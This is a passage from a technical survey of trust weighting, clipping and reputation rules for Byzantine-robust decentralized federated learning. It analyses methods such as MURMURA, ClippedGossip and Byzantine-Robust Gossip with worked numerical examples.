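| Threshold at 0.5 | 0.35 | 0.35 | 0.31 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Ramp from 0.2 to 0.8 | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.025 | 0 | 0.525 |
| Capped line, 0.15·T | 0.135 | 0.135 | 0.12 | 0.045 | 0.015 | 0.55 |

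### What normalising discards

Now suppose all five scores are 0.1. The proportional rule gives each neighbour a weight of 0.2, the same as if the receiver trusted all of them fully. The capped line gives each neighbour 0.015, and the receiver keeps a weight of 0.925 on its own model. If all five send the same bad model at distance 10 from the receiver's, the receiver moves by 10 under the proportional rule and by 0.75 under the capped line.

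Normalising discards the absolute level of trust. The proportional rule keeps only the ratios between scores, and a softmax keeps only the differences, so neither can reduce the neighbours' total weight when every neighbour is bad. Reserving a fixed share for the receiver limits the neighbours' total influence but doesn't restore the missing information. With α = 0.55, the proportional rule gives the original five neighbours the same weights as the capped line: 0.135, 0.135, 0.12, 0.045 and 0.015. When all the scores fall to 0.1, it still gives the neighbours 0.45 in total, six times as much as the capped line.

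Normalised weights also become more sensitive to errors when all the scores are low. With five scores of 0.1, the slope of the proportional rule is 1.6, more than five times the slope for the fourth neighbour in the original example.

A hard threshold solves the problem only for neighbours that score below it. Five neighbours with trust scores of 0.51 pass a threshold of 0.5 and get as much weight as five with scores of 1.

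The problem can arise even when some participants are reliable. *Robust Server Defense Against Unreliable Clients in One-Shot Fair Collaborative Machine Learning* (2026) reports that FedNolowe, a rule based on normalised losses, gave five clients weights of 0.23, 0.23, 0.18, 0.19 and 0.18, although three of the clients were unreliable. Any three of these weights add up to more than half of the total, so the unreliable clients held most of the weight.

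A rule that doesn't normalise its weights needs to assign the leftover weight to something. *Adaptive Federated Learning Defences via Trust-Aware Deep Q-Networks* (2025) multiplies each client's share of the data by its trust score and adds up the results, without assigning the remainder to anything. This is harmless if the clients send changes to a model, because the server takes a smaller step. But if they send whole models, as the formula seems to imply, combining models from five clients with equal data and trust scores of 0.1 would shrink every parameter to about a tenth of its size.

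Yemini, Nedić and colleagues (2021), in *Characterizing Trust and Resilience in Distributed Consensus for Cyberphysical Systems*, return the remainder to the receiver. They study agents such as robots that repeatedly average a single number and judge one another by evidence from outside the data, such as the direction of a wireless signal. If an agent trusts n neighbours, it gives each of them a weight of

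1 / max(m, n + 1)

and keeps the rest. The constant m sets the ceiling. With m = 6, three trusted neighbours get 0.17 each and the agent keeps 0.5. If it trusts only one, that neighbour still gets 0.17, whereas BALANCE with α = 0.5 would give a sole accepted neighbour 0.5. Distrusting one neighbour therefore doesn't strengthen the others, at least while n is below m. However, this rule decides only whether to trust a neighbour, so one that barely passes gets as much weight as the best.

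*Adaptive Decentralized Federated Learning for Robust Optimization* (2025) keeps the averaging weights unchanged and multiplies each participant's learning rate by a trust weight between 0 and 1. A participant with a trust weight of 0 can still average models and pass them on, but its data no longer affect them. This suits participants with faulty data rather than malicious ones, which could ignore the lower learning rate.

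### MURMURA

*Evidential Trust-Aware Model Personalization in Decentralized Federated Learning for Wearable IoT* (Rangwala, Sinnott and Buyya, 2025) combines several of these functions in MURMURA, a method for smartwatches and other wearable sensors. The receiver runs each neighbour's model on up to 100 of its own validation examples and records the model's accuracy a and average uncertainty u.

The uncertainty comes from a technique called evidential deep learning. The network outputs an amount of evidence for each of the K classes, and the method turns these amounts into probabilities. If e_k is the evidence for class k and E is the total, then

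probability of class k = (e_k + 1)/(K + E), and u = K/(K + E)

*probly* (2026), a paper on uncertainty-aware machine learning, calls u the vacuity. The vacuity is 1 when the network has no evidence and approaches 0 as evidence accumulates.

Suppose the task is to recognise six activities. A model that produces 54 units of evidence for walking and none for anything else has u = 6/60 = 0.1 and gives walking a probability of 92%. A model that produces 27 units each for going upstairs and going downstairs has the same total evidence, so its u is also 0.1, but the evidence is ambiguous and each activity gets a probability of only 47%. A model trained on entirely different activities should produce little evidence, so its u should be near 1. Rangwala and colleagues want to exclude such models but keep those whose uncertainty comes from ambiguous data.

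With the published settings, the trust score is

T_ij = (1 − u) · (0.5 + 0.5a)

If u is above 0.7, the receiver also multiplies the score by e^(−(u − 0.7)). It then rejects neighbours below a threshold of

0.3 · (1 − 0.5 · e^(−p))

where p is the fraction of training completed. The threshold rises from 0.15 at the start to 0.21 halfway through and 0.245 at the end. It starts low because every model is uncertain before it has learned much. Even at the end it is lenient, because a model with 90% accuracy passes unless its uncertainty exceeds about 0.73.

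The receiver normalises the scores of the neighbours that pass, averages their models with the resulting weights, and mixes that average with its own model, which gets a self-weight ω (0.5 by default). If no neighbour passes, the receiver keeps its own model. In the five-neighbour example, the neighbour with a score of 0.1 fails and the other four get weights of 0.155, 0.155, 0.138 and 0.052.

The self-weight limits the neighbours' combined weight to half, but MURMURA still ignores the absolute level of trust when it divides that half among them. At the end of training, five neighbours with scores of 0.25 each get a weight of 0.1 and together supply half of the receiver's new model, the same as five with scores of 0.9. Five with scores of 0.24 would get no weight, and the receiver would train alone.

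The formula also gives passing scores to models that are confidently wrong. A model with zero accuracy and an uncertainty of 0.1 scores 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.45 and passes easily. If accuracy had a weight of 0.9 instead of 0.5, the same model would score 0.09 and fail.

A malicious neighbour can fake a low uncertainty because it controls the model that produces the evidence. The network computes evidence by raising e to the power of each raw output, so adding 5 to every raw output multiplies all the evidence by about 148 without changing the predicted class. Suppose a model guesses among six activities and produces a total evidence of 1. Its uncertainty is 6/7 ≈ 0.86, its trust score is about 0.07, and the receiver rejects it. After 5 is added to each raw output, its uncertainty is 0.04 and its trust score is 0.56, although its accuracy is the same.

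Even an honest model's uncertainty is only a rough guide. *An Epistemic Position-Based Click Model* (2026), which applies the technique to clicks on ranked results, summarises proofs that the usual training objectives push the network towards complete certainty. It also cites the view that practitioners should treat evidential uncertainty as a useful heuristic rather than an exact measurement. MURMURA counters the push towards certainty by penalising evidence for wrong classes during training.

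### MURMURA's results

Rangwala and colleagues tested MURMURA with 30 participants, all linked to one another, over 30 rounds. The data were smartphone motion recordings, readings from three body-worn sensors, and pulse and motion readings. The table gives average accuracy in percent over five runs. The figure before the slash is for very uneven data, where each participant has mostly one or two activities, and the one after it is for nearly IID data.

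| Method | Smartphone motion | Body-worn sensors | Pulse and motion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain averaging | 85.6 / 98.5 | 90.5 / 89.2 | 26.6 / 72.9 |
| BALANCE | 75.3 / 99.2 | 98.4 / 84.0 | 52.3 / 67.6 |
| SketchGuard | 94.4 / 99.0 | 97.9 / 92.1 | 54.2 / 67.6 |
| UBAR | 85.6 / 97.4 | 87.5 / 86.3 | 75.9 / 73.2 |
| MURMURA | 95.4 / 98.4 | 98.8 / 90.0 | 63.9 / 72.6 |

On very uneven data, MURMURA did best on the first two datasets, but only by 1.0 and 0.4 points. On the pulse data, it was 12 points behind UBAR. Rangwala and colleagues explain that few participants had compatible peers there, so MURMURA's strict filtering left them training almost alone. On nearly IID data, MURMURA was not the best method on any dataset.

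The paper's headline result is that MURMURA loses only 0.9 points of accuracy on average when the data goes from nearly IID to very uneven, compared with 19.3 for plain averaging. But this average combines losses of 3.0 and 8.7 points on two datasets with a gain of 8.8 on the third. Accuracy probably rose on the third because a participant with only one or two activities has an easier task. A participant training alone might also do very well on that task, but the paper gives no local-only baseline.

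MURMURA reached its highest accuracy after an average of 4 rounds, compared with 29.5 for plain averaging. This is encouraging for devices with small batteries, but a method that stops improving early also does well on this measure.

Most of the settings had little effect on accuracy. When Rangwala and colleagues varied the trust threshold, the uncertainty threshold and the weight on accuracy, the standard deviation of accuracy across the values of each setting was at most 0.4 points. For the self-weight it was 3.7 points on the pulse data, so the total weight the receiver gave its neighbours seems to have mattered more than these details of how it chose among them. No run left uncertainty out of the trust score, so the results don't show that including it works better than using accuracy alone.

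All participants in these experiments were honest, and the links never changed. *Trust-Aware Topology Learning for Dynamic Decentralized Federated Learning under Adversaries* (Vaishnav, Rangwala and colleagues, 2026) builds on MURMURA to handle attackers and changing links.

### Reputation-weighted averaging in OpenCLAW-Nexus

Jia, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *OpenCLAW-Nexus*, use normalised weights with neither a ceiling nor a self-weight. A participant with n_k examples and reputation r_k gets a weight of

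n_k · r_k / Σ_j n_j · r_j

A participant's reputation is roughly the share of recent rounds in which most evaluators found that its update improved accuracy on a public set of test images. Unlike the receivers described so far, the participants use these weights to build one shared model, which they accept or reject by a vote weighted by reputation.

If participants report their own number of examples n_k, as in CRAD, they can gain weight by exaggerating it. Claiming ten times as many examples can increase their weight up to tenfold, which can offset a low reputation.

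The reputations also separate participants less than the paper's convergence argument suggests. Jia and colleagues argue that the reputations of Byzantine participants fall towards 0, so that only honest models count in the end. In their deployment, after about 50 rounds, honest participants had reputations above 0.85 and unreliable ones below 0.40. Suppose that 20 of 100 participants are unreliable and all have equal amounts of data. At 0.40 and 0.85, the unreliable ones together hold

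20 × 0.40 / (20 × 0.40 + 80 × 0.85) ≈ 10.5%

of the weight, compared with 20% under equal weighting. The reputations have only halved their influence.

Even 0.40 is lower than the paper's theory predicts. The unreliable participants failed in 40% of rounds, so their reputations should settle near 0.60, their success rate, or slightly lower if evaluators make mistakes. At 0.60, they would hold 15% of the weight.

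The main experiments used 200 GPU machines across three cloud providers to train on non-IID CIFAR-10 images. The system selected 100 machines each round and added noise during training to protect privacy. Accuracy was 77.3% without attackers. When 20% of participants reversed their updates, accuracy was 72.6%, compared with 71.4% for BALANCE and 73.1% for FLTrust, which ran on a server with its own trusted data. Under the "a little is enough" attack, accuracy was 67.3%, compared with 58.4% for Krum. The backdoor test measured only accuracy on ordinary images, so it can't show whether reputation weighting stops a backdoor.

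Most of these figures come from single runs, and Jia and colleagues say that the 1.2-point lead over BALANCE is too small to be significant. Choosing participants had a larger effect. When 20% of candidates were unreliable, 91.9% of rounds succeeded with selection based partly on reputation, compared with 71.8% with random selection. Leaving a participant out of a round sets its weight to zero, which gives much stronger protection than halving it.

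### What a ceiling costs

Good neighbours help less when their weights are capped. In the original example, the capped line leaves 55% of the weight with the receiver, even though three neighbours look reliable. If every model contains the same amount of independent noise from training, averaging cuts the noise to 51% of its original size with proportional weights, but only to 60% with the capped line.

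The slowdown is greater for a receiver with few neighbours. Suppose a receiver's model has gone wrong while the receiver was offline, and its only neighbour has a good model and a trust score of 0.9. With c = 0.15, the neighbour gets a weight of 0.135, and the receiver needs five rounds of averaging to halve the gap between the two models. With normalised weights and α = 0.5, it needs one round.

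Raising c speeds this up but also raises the influence of a neighbour that the receiver trusts by mistake. Because c limits each neighbour separately, several neighbours can still dominate the average together. With c = 0.15, five colluders with perfect scores make up 75% of it. To guarantee itself a share ω, the receiver must keep c at or below (1 − ω) divided by the number of neighbours, which is 0.1 for five neighbours and ω = 0.5, but good neighbours then help even less.

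A ceiling on weight also leaves distance unlimited, so the receiver needs clipping too.

### Starting scores for new peers

A receiver knows nothing about a new peer, but it needs a starting trust score to compute the peer's weight. Every peer starts with the same score, so normalisation gives all neighbours equal weight in the first round of training, whether that score is 0.1 or 1. Jia and colleagues start every peer at 0.5, and for the first 50 of 100 rounds their method did about as well as weighting by data alone.

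The starting score matters more when peers join later. If five newcomers join the original five neighbours with a starting score of 0.5, they get 2.5/5.5 ≈ 45% of the neighbours' weight under the proportional rule, compared with 14% if they start at 0.1. FLARE also starts clients at 0.5, while the method based on deep Q-networks starts them at 1, which gives an unknown client as much trust as the best established one.

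A starting score of 0.5 also gives an unknown peer more weight than one with a bad record, so a participant whose reputation has fallen to 0.4 would gain weight by returning under a new name. OpenCLAW-Nexus discourages this by barring new identities for 100 cycles from coordinating the averaging and from taking part in the most important votes.

With the capped line, a low starting score means the receiver gives its neighbours little weight from the first round. If every neighbour starts at 0.1, the receiver with c = 0.15 and five neighbours trains almost alone until it has evidence about them. The drawback is that models that drift apart early may be harder to average later.

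A starting score of zero works only if the receiver can judge a model without averaging it. It can do this with a validation set, and MURMURA needs no starting score because it recomputes every score each round. DeFTA bases its scores on the results of averaging, so a neighbour that started at zero would never enter the average and its score could never improve.

Yemini and colleagues have agents observe their neighbours for a while before averaging anything. Each observation is a number from 0 to 1, and an agent trusts a neighbour if its observations average at least 0.5. If an honest neighbour's long-run average is 0.5 + d, the probability of wrongly distrusting it after n observations is at most e^(−2nd²). About 150 observations are enough to guarantee an error rate below 5% when d = 0.1, and 38 are enough when d = 0.2.

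*The Role of Confidence for Trust-based Resilient Consensus (Extended Version)* (Ballotta and Yemini, 2024) replaces the waiting period with a gradual start. Each agent gives its own starting value a weight of λ, which shrinks exponentially, and multiplies all the other weights by 1 − λ. If λ starts at 0.9 and shrinks by about 5% per round, trusted neighbours get 10% of their normal weight at first, 45% after 10 rounds and 93% after 50. In DFL, the receiver would presumably use its current model in place of its starting value, since an untrained model is useless.

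The share λ depends on how long the agent has been running, not on how long it has been connected to each neighbour. Ballotta and Yemini assume a fixed network, where these two durations are the same. In a network that peers can join at any time, a newcomer in round 50 would get 93% of the normal weight as soon as it was trusted. To avoid this, the receiver would need a separate λ for each neighbour.

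## How can a receiver cap the distance a neighbour moves it?

One extreme value can pull an average of a few models far from the rest, just as it can with a few measurements. If nine people measure a table as 2 metres long and a tenth writes down 200 by mistake, the mean is 21.8 metres. Statisticians describe this sensitivity with an influence function, which gives the effect of one observation on an estimate as a function of its distance from the rest. Strictly, it applies to an observation that makes up a vanishingly small share of the data, but its shape is also useful for averages of a few models.

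The mean's influence function is a straight line, so an observation twice as far away has twice the effect. For an estimator that Peter Huber proposed in 1964, the function follows the same line up to a cut-off and then levels off. For redescending estimators, it rises at first but falls back to zero for distant observations, so a gross error has no effect.

With clipping, a neighbour's influence grows with its distance from the receiver up to the clipping radius and then stays constant, as in Huber's estimator. Rejection gives a redescending influence function, which drops abruptly to zero beyond the acceptance radius. Suppose a neighbour has a weight of 0.05, both radii are 2, and the receiver adds the weight of any rejected model to its own. The table shows how far the neighbour moves the receiver under each rule.

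| Distance of the neighbour's model | 1 | 2 | 3 | 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain averaging | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.15 | 50 |
| Clipping at 2 | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Gradual rejection from 2 to 4 | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0 |
| Rejection at 2 | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0 | 0 |

An attacker that knows the radius can move the receiver by 0.10 under any of the last three rules. Rejection is better against faults, because a scrambled model rarely lands just inside the radius.

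Clipping makes better use than BALANCE of honest neighbours whose models are far away. In the earlier example, a receiver had drifted to 2.5 while nine healthy neighbours were at 0 and a faulty one was at 4. BALANCE rejected the healthy models and moved the receiver further away, to 3.25. With a weight of 0.05 for each neighbour and a clipping radius of 2.2, the healthy models would together move the receiver 0.99 towards 0, and the faulty one would move it 0.075 the other way. The receiver would end up at about 1.59, close to the 1.45 that plain averaging would give.

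### ClippedGossip

In ClippedGossip, the rule that He and colleagues propose, the receiver shortens each neighbour's difference from its own model to at most τ before averaging:

x_i (new) = x_i + Σ_j w_ij · clip(x_j − x_i), where clip(z) = z · min(1, τ/‖z‖)

If a neighbour's model differs from the receiver's only in two parameters, by 30 and 40, the distance between them is 50. With a clipping threshold of τ = 5, the receiver scales these differences down to 3 and 4. Clipping keeps the direction of the difference, so a poisoned model still moves the receiver's model in the direction its sender intended, but less far.

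Each Byzantine neighbour can now move the receiver by at most w_ij · τ. These movements add up to the most when they all point the same way, so together the Byzantine neighbours move it by at most

Σ_j w_ij · τ = δ · τ

where the sum covers only the Byzantine neighbours. The limit holds whatever they send and however they collude. For example, four Byzantine neighbours with weights of 0.05 have δ = 0.2, and with τ = 3 they can move the receiver by at most 0.6 per round. If low trust scores cut each weight to 0.01, the limit falls to 0.12. If the receiver also lowers τ to 1, it falls to 0.04.

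Bad neighbours can together move the receiver by at most the clipping threshold τ times their total weight δ. Clipping limits this distance through τ, and trust scores limit it through δ. Lowering τ also limits how far honest neighbours can move the receiver, whereas accurate trust scores take weight only from bad ones. But the receiver can't be sure that its trust scores are accurate, and it doesn't know δ, so the only limit it can calculate for certain is τ times the total weight of all its neighbours.

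### The radius that balances two errors

A small τ limits attackers but also shortens useful differences between honest models. He and colleagues choose τ to balance the two errors. If an honest neighbour is at distance d and d is greater than τ, clipping removes d − τ from the difference, which is less than d²/τ. Write S for the sum of w_ij · d² over the honest neighbours. The error from clipping them is then at most S/τ, and the error from the Byzantine neighbours is at most δτ. The total, S/τ + δτ, is smallest when the two parts are equal, which gives

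τ = √(S/δ), with each error at most √(δS)

Suppose nine honest neighbours each have a weight of 0.05 and lie at distance 1, so S = 0.45. With a Byzantine weight of δ = 0.05, the best radius is 3 and the attackers can move the receiver by 0.15. With δ = 0.2, the best radius is 1.5 and they can move it by 0.3. Quadrupling the Byzantine weight only doubles the distance the attackers can move the receiver, because the receiver halves its clipping radius.

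This square root reappears in the main theorem. Let ρ² be the average squared distance of the honest models from their mean, and δ_max the largest Byzantine weight at any honest receiver. After one round of ClippedGossip, the average squared distance from that original mean is at most

(1 − γ + c√δ_max)² · ρ²

Without attackers, averaging would multiply the distance by at most 1 − γ, where γ is the spectral gap. Attackers and clipping can add up to c√δ_max to this factor. If c√δ_max is larger than γ, the theorem no longer guarantees that averaging brings the honest models closer to their mean.

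In the proof, the constant c is √32, or about 5.7, so the guarantee requires δ_max to be below γ²/32. He and colleagues give γ = 0.35 with 10% attackers as an example of conditions under which ClippedGossip is provably robust, but at that γ their constant allows only 0.38%. The proof can be tightened, for instance by using the fact that d − τ is never more than d²/(4τ). For a single averaging step, this and a similar improvement reduce c to 2, which still allows only 3.1% attackers.

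### The error floor

A second theorem covers training. It applies to neural networks and requires participants to use momentum. As training continues, the average squared slope of the honest participants' combined loss falls towards a floor of order

δ_max · ζ² / γ²

Here ζ² limits how much the honest participants' data pull their models in different directions. It bounds the average squared distance between one participant's gradient and the mean gradient at any given model. The floor disappears with IID data, where ζ is 0, but more training does not remove it when the data are non-IID.

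A participant that trains alone stops where its own gradient is zero, and the squared slope of the combined loss there is typically about ζ². The theorem therefore guarantees an improvement over training alone only if δ_max/γ² is well below 1, and the ratio must be smaller still once the theorem's constants are included. With δ_max = 0.01, the ratio is 0.25 at γ = 0.2 and 1 at γ = 0.1. This comparison measures loss on everyone's data, and a participant that cares only about its own data has less to gain.

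### One attacker at the bottleneck

The floor depends so strongly on γ because attackers do the most damage where honest peers have few links. The extreme case is the network from the earlier thought experiment, which He and colleagues call a dumbbell. Its two groups share one honest link, and if a single Byzantine peer is linked to both, any rule will have an error of at least 0.25 in one of the two possible worlds.

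The attacker can do this with very few of the network's links. With 100 honest peers in each group, there are 9,900 links inside the groups, one between them and two to the attacker. The attacker controls only 0.02% of the links, but the unavoidable error is as large as before. In larger networks, the attacker's share is smaller and the error stays the same.

The connection between the two groups is weak. In an example with ten peers in each group, every peer in A starts at 0, every peer in B starts at 1, and the honest link between the groups has a weight of 1/11. In one round, the linked peer in A moves by 1/11, so A's average moves by only 1/110. B's average moves equally far the other way, and the gap between the groups closes by about 1.8%. This puts γ at roughly 0.018, and He and colleagues report 0.0154 for the same network. A Byzantine neighbour with the same weight as the honest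 link can cancel all of this progress.

The proof covers every rule that relies only on the messages peers send. Evidence from another source could distinguish the two worlds, so it could help in a network where no choice of τ can. For example, if the peer in A could tell from the direction of a wireless signal that one of its outside neighbours was an impostor, it could give that neighbour no weight.

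### ClippedGossip in experiments

He and colleagues first tested the dumbbell without attackers. The ten participants in group A had images of the digits 0 to 4, and the ten in group B had 5 to 9. With UBAR, the trimmed mean and the geometric median (the point with the smallest total distance to the received models), group A's averaged model reached only 50% accuracy and never learned the other five digits, because the one model that arrived from B was an outlier among the models from A. ClippedGossip did as well as plain averaging. It shortened the difference between the receiver's model and B's but still included that difference every round, which was enough for information to spread.

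A second link between the groups raised γ from 0.0154 to 0.0286. This sped up ClippedGossip and plain averaging, but the other three rules stayed at 50%. All three exceeded 50% only when He and colleagues also averaged random pairs of received models before applying the rule.

Even with IID data, some rules failed to bring the groups together. When He and colleagues used the geometric median and the trimmed mean on CIFAR-10 photographs, averaging the models within one group gave over 80% accuracy, so testing one group alone would not have revealed the problem. Averaging across both groups gave less than 30%, because each group had settled on a different solution.

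The evidence also favours ClippedGossip when there are attackers, but most of it comes from small networks and single runs. In two networks with nine or ten honest participants, two attackers and non-IID digit data, ClippedGossip did best across the attacks and the geometric median came second.

The Dissensus attack, which He and colleagues designed, tests the theory more directly. The attacker works out how far the honest neighbours will pull a receiver and pulls the opposite way. If nine honest neighbours with weights of 0.05 are at distance 1 in the same direction, they pull the receiver by 0.45. One attacker with the same weight must send a model at distance 9 the opposite way to hold the receiver still. If the receiver caps the distance at τ = 3, the attacker can cancel only a third of the pull. On the dumbbell, accuracy fell considerably as the attackers' weight rose, as the theorem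 predicts.

A simpler test used four honest peers, two holding the number 0 and two holding 200, with attackers beside the middle two. ClippedGossip's error grew almost in proportion to δ/γ², while the median and the trimmed mean had large errors even when δ was small and γ was large. However, ClippedGossip's results in this test relied on the theoretical radius, which a real receiver could not calculate.

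ClippedGossip also kept working in a ring of five honest participants in which one had mostly Byzantine neighbours. This result is less impressive because the data were IID and τ was only 0.1, so the participants may have been close to training alone, which works reasonably well with IID data.

### Choosing τ without knowing who is honest

The theoretical radius, √(S/δ), depends on which neighbours are honest. Gaucher, Dieuleveut and Hendrikx (2024), in *Byzantine-Robust Gossip*, object that this contradicts the problem's basic assumption that a receiver cannot identify its honest neighbours. A receiver that could identify them could ignore the rest.

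He and colleagues mostly use a fixed τ in their experiments, but they also offer an adaptive rule. The receiver starts with itself and adds its nearest neighbours until their combined weight reaches 1 − δ_max. It then sets τ to the square root of the sum of w_ij · d² over that set. They describe the result as slightly smaller than the theoretical radius, but the formula omits the division by δ. In the example with nine honest neighbours at distance 1 and one distant attacker with weight 0.05, the formula gives τ = 0.67 instead of 3. The receiver would then shrink every honest difference by a third. This is safe but slows learning, and the theorem doesn't cover it.

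*Byzantine-Robust Gossip* offers a rule that is easier to apply. The receiver clips twice as many neighbours as the number of Byzantine neighbours it is set to tolerate, starting with the farthest. For example, if a receiver with ten neighbours is set to tolerate two attackers, and the four largest distances are 1,000, 50, 2.0 and 1.8, it sets τ to 1.8. With at most two attackers, at least two of the four farthest neighbours must be honest, so the attackers can't raise τ above the second-largest honest distance. The drawback is that the receiver clips four neighbours even if all ten are honest.

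In later work, Gaucher and colleagues adapt this rule to unequal weights. The receiver chooses the Byzantine weight b it wants to tolerate, then lowers τ until neighbours at distance τ or more hold a total weight of at least 2b. The table compares the Byzantine weights for which each theorem guarantees that honest models move closer together, assuming that each receiver keeps at least half of the weight for itself.

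| Clipping rule | Must know who is honest | Limit on δ | γ = 0.35 | γ = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ClippedGossip, theoretical τ | Yes | γ²/32 | 0.38% | 0.03% |
| Clip twice the number of attackers | No | γ²/4 | 3.1% | 0.25% |
| Clip twice the attackers' weight | No | γ/4 | 8.8% | 2.5% |

The last rule's guarantee is within a factor of two of the best possible. Gaucher and colleagues prove that once δ reaches γ/2, no rule can guarantee an improvement in every network with that connectivity, even if receivers give their honest neighbours far more weight. In a fully connected network with equal weights, their rule tolerates just under one fifth Byzantine peers, and the limit for any rule is one third. Their analysis also favours clipping over rejection, because a similar rule that rejects the farthest neighbours has a guarantee for only half as much Byzantine weight.

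The radius in these rules shrinks as honest models converge. With a fixed τ, attackers can still push a receiver by δτ when all the honest models are identical, so averaging then makes things worse. No fixed radius therefore meets Gaucher and colleagues' definition of robustness.

An adaptive radius can fail when the receiver underestimates the attackers' weight. Suppose a receiver sets b to 0.03, so it looks for the farthest neighbours with a total weight of 0.06. If attackers at distance 1,000 actually hold 0.10, they make up all of that 0.06. The receiver then sets τ to 1,000, and the attackers can move it by 100. A receiver could protect itself by also setting a fixed maximum radius and using the smaller of the two, but the theorem wouldn't apply in rounds where the fixed radius was smaller.

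Researchers disagree about how much the choice of radius τ matters. He et al. found similar accuracy with radii from 0.1 to 10, whereas Gaucher et al. call the radius a very sensitive parameter. He et al. tested against bit flipping, label flipping and "a little is enough", none of which adapts to τ. An attacker that does adapt can move the receiver 100 times as far at τ = 10 as at τ = 0.1.

*Byzantine-Robust Gossip* tests attacks that do exploit the radius. In a fully connected network of 20 peers averaging random numbers, Gaucher and colleagues compared their rule with a version of He and colleagues' rule that clips just one more neighbour than there are attackers. Gaucher and colleagues' rule did better under the worst attack, except with a single attacker, when the two rules are the same. He and colleagues' looser version did better when the Byzantine peers did no harm.

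The paper also introduces a stronger attack, Spectral Heterogeneity, which finds the two most weakly connected parts of the network and pushes their models apart. When Gaucher and colleagues later trained digit classifiers in a sparse network, this attack disrupted ClippedGossip more than Dissensus did. The rule that clips twice the attackers' weight performed well.

### What happens when trust sets the weights

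The δτ limit holds for any weights, but the convergence theorems require any two honest peers to give each other the same weight, and trust is often one-sided. Suppose peer i is at 0 and peer j is at 10. Peer i gives j a weight of 0.3, while j gives i only 0.1. In one round i moves to 3 and j to 9, so their average rises from 5 to 6. If they keep averaging, both end up at 7.5, because j counts for three times as much as i.

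This may be desirable if j's model is better. But the theorems measure error from the plain average of the honest models, so they offer no guarantee for the result. Unequal clipping radii also shift the average. If both peers use a weight of 0.2 but i clips at 5 and j at 10, i moves up by 1 and j moves down by 2, which lowers their average from 5 to 4.5. Gaucher and colleagues' theory allows for this shift but still requires equal weights.

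Two peers could restore symmetry by telling each other their weights and both using the smaller one. A Byzantine neighbour that lied about its weight could then never raise the receiver's. Experiments by He and colleagues use a similar safeguard, in which a pair's weight depends on whichever peer has more links. With trust weights, though, an attacker would learn from the exchange how much each neighbour trusts it. If one peer mistakenly distrusted the other, the link would also weaken in both directions.

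Distrusting an honest peer is harmful because it lowers the spectral gap, γ. In the dumbbell, the two peers at the ends of the honest link have the most different data, so validation on local images is likely to make them distrust each other. If each cuts the other's weight from 1/11 to 1/110, γ falls from about 0.018 to 0.0018. Trust weighting would then have to cut the attackers' weight to a hundredth of its original value to keep δ_max/γ² unchanged. If the two peers reject each other completely, the groups are disconnected, γ is 0, and the theorems don't apply.

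Even reducing all weights equally weakens He and colleagues' guarantee. If every neighbour starts with a trust score of 0.1 instead of 1 under the capped line, both δ and γ fall to a tenth, so δ_max/γ² rises tenfold. The later condition, δ < γ/4, is unaffected, so this penalty may come partly from how they prove their theorem. But weak averaging does have a real drawback, because training on different data pulls honest models apart every round, and smaller weights bring them back together more slowly.

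Trust scores also change during training, while these theorems assume fixed weights. He and colleagues leave changing networks to future work.

### A limit per round

Like BALANCE's acceptance radius, clipping with a fixed τ limits how far neighbours can move a receiver in one round but not in total, so slow drift is still possible.

An adaptive radius limits the total when peers only average and don't train, because τ shrinks as the honest models converge. The limit can still be very loose. Write q for the Byzantine weight as a fraction of the most that Gaucher and colleagues' theorem tolerates. In one round, attackers can shift the average of the honest models by at most √(γq) times those models' initial spread. Over any number of rounds, the limit is

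√(4q/(γ(1 − q)²))

times the initial spread. With γ = 0.1 and q = 0.5, the limit is 22% of the spread in one round but about nine times the spread in the long run. The honest peers could agree perfectly on a model far from their original average. During training, the honest models also keep moving apart, so τ never shrinks to zero and the attackers can keep pushing.

One rule in *Byzantine-Robust Gossip* keeps a running total of past radii to limit the bias that attackers could have introduced so far. All peers use the same radius, τ, and the rule sets it to zero when further averaging could do more harm than good. Gaucher and colleagues prove that, under this rule, the total squared error of the honest peers never increases if the attackers have few enough links. However, the peers must coordinate to choose the radius, and honest peers may never reach agreement. In a sparse test network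 where each honest peer had two Byzantine neighbours, the rule prevented all communication from the first round.

The running total applies to the whole network, so it doesn't identify the neighbour responsible. ClippedGossip keeps no record, so if a receiver has clipped the same neighbour in the same direction for 100 rounds, that neighbour still has the same weight in round 101.

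## How should trust change over time, and how can it be gamed?

A receiver that keeps a record of past rounds can lower the weight of a neighbour that keeps sending harmful models, which clipping alone never does. The receiver needs a rule for combining each new observation of a neighbour with the old ones. An observation is a number from 0 (bad behaviour) to 1 (good behaviour), such as the accuracy of the neighbour's latest model on the receiver's validation images.

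### Moving averages and counts

A common rule is the exponential moving average:

T_ij (new) = (1 − ρ) · T_ij + ρ · observation

Here ρ is the share of the new score that comes from the latest observation. With ρ = 0.2, the last three rounds make up about half of the score, and the observation from ten rounds earlier makes up 2%. If chance errors are independent between rounds, the score has a third of the error of a single observation. With ρ = 0.02 it has a tenth, but it reacts much more slowly. If a neighbour with a score of 0.9 starts getting observations of 0, its score falls below 0.5 after 3 rounds with ρ = 0.2 and after 30 with ρ = 0.02.

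The receiver can also count good and bad rounds. After g good rounds and b bad ones, the score is

T_ij = (g + 1)/(g + b + 2)

This score is the mean of a Beta distribution, which describes how likely each long-run rate of good conduct is, given the counts of good and bad rounds. Nine good rounds and one bad one give a score of 0.83, and 90 good and 10 bad give 0.89. The standard deviations are 0.10 and 0.03, so a cautious receiver can subtract them from the scores and use 0.73 and 0.86. A moving average does not show how much evidence it is based on.

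Plain counts give old rounds as much weight as new ones, so a neighbour with 500 good rounds can misbehave for 500 more before its score falls to 0.5. The usual remedy is to multiply both counts by a factor such as 0.98 each round before adding the new observation. The total then never exceeds 50, and even a neighbour with a perfect record falls below 0.5 after 35 bad rounds. Once the total is close to 50, the score behaves almost exactly like a moving average with ρ = 0.02.

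*A Lightweight Reputation-Based Mechanism for Incentivizing Cooperation in Decentralized Federated Learning* (Herath, Mahangade and Bagchi, 2025), from Purdue University, uses a lifetime count without such decay. It defines a neighbour's trustworthiness as the share of its models that survived the receiver's trimming step, Multi-Krum. Multi-Krum discards the models that lie farthest from the others, so the score reflects how often the neighbour's past models were similar to the rest. Participants use this score to decide whose models to request and whose requests to answer first.

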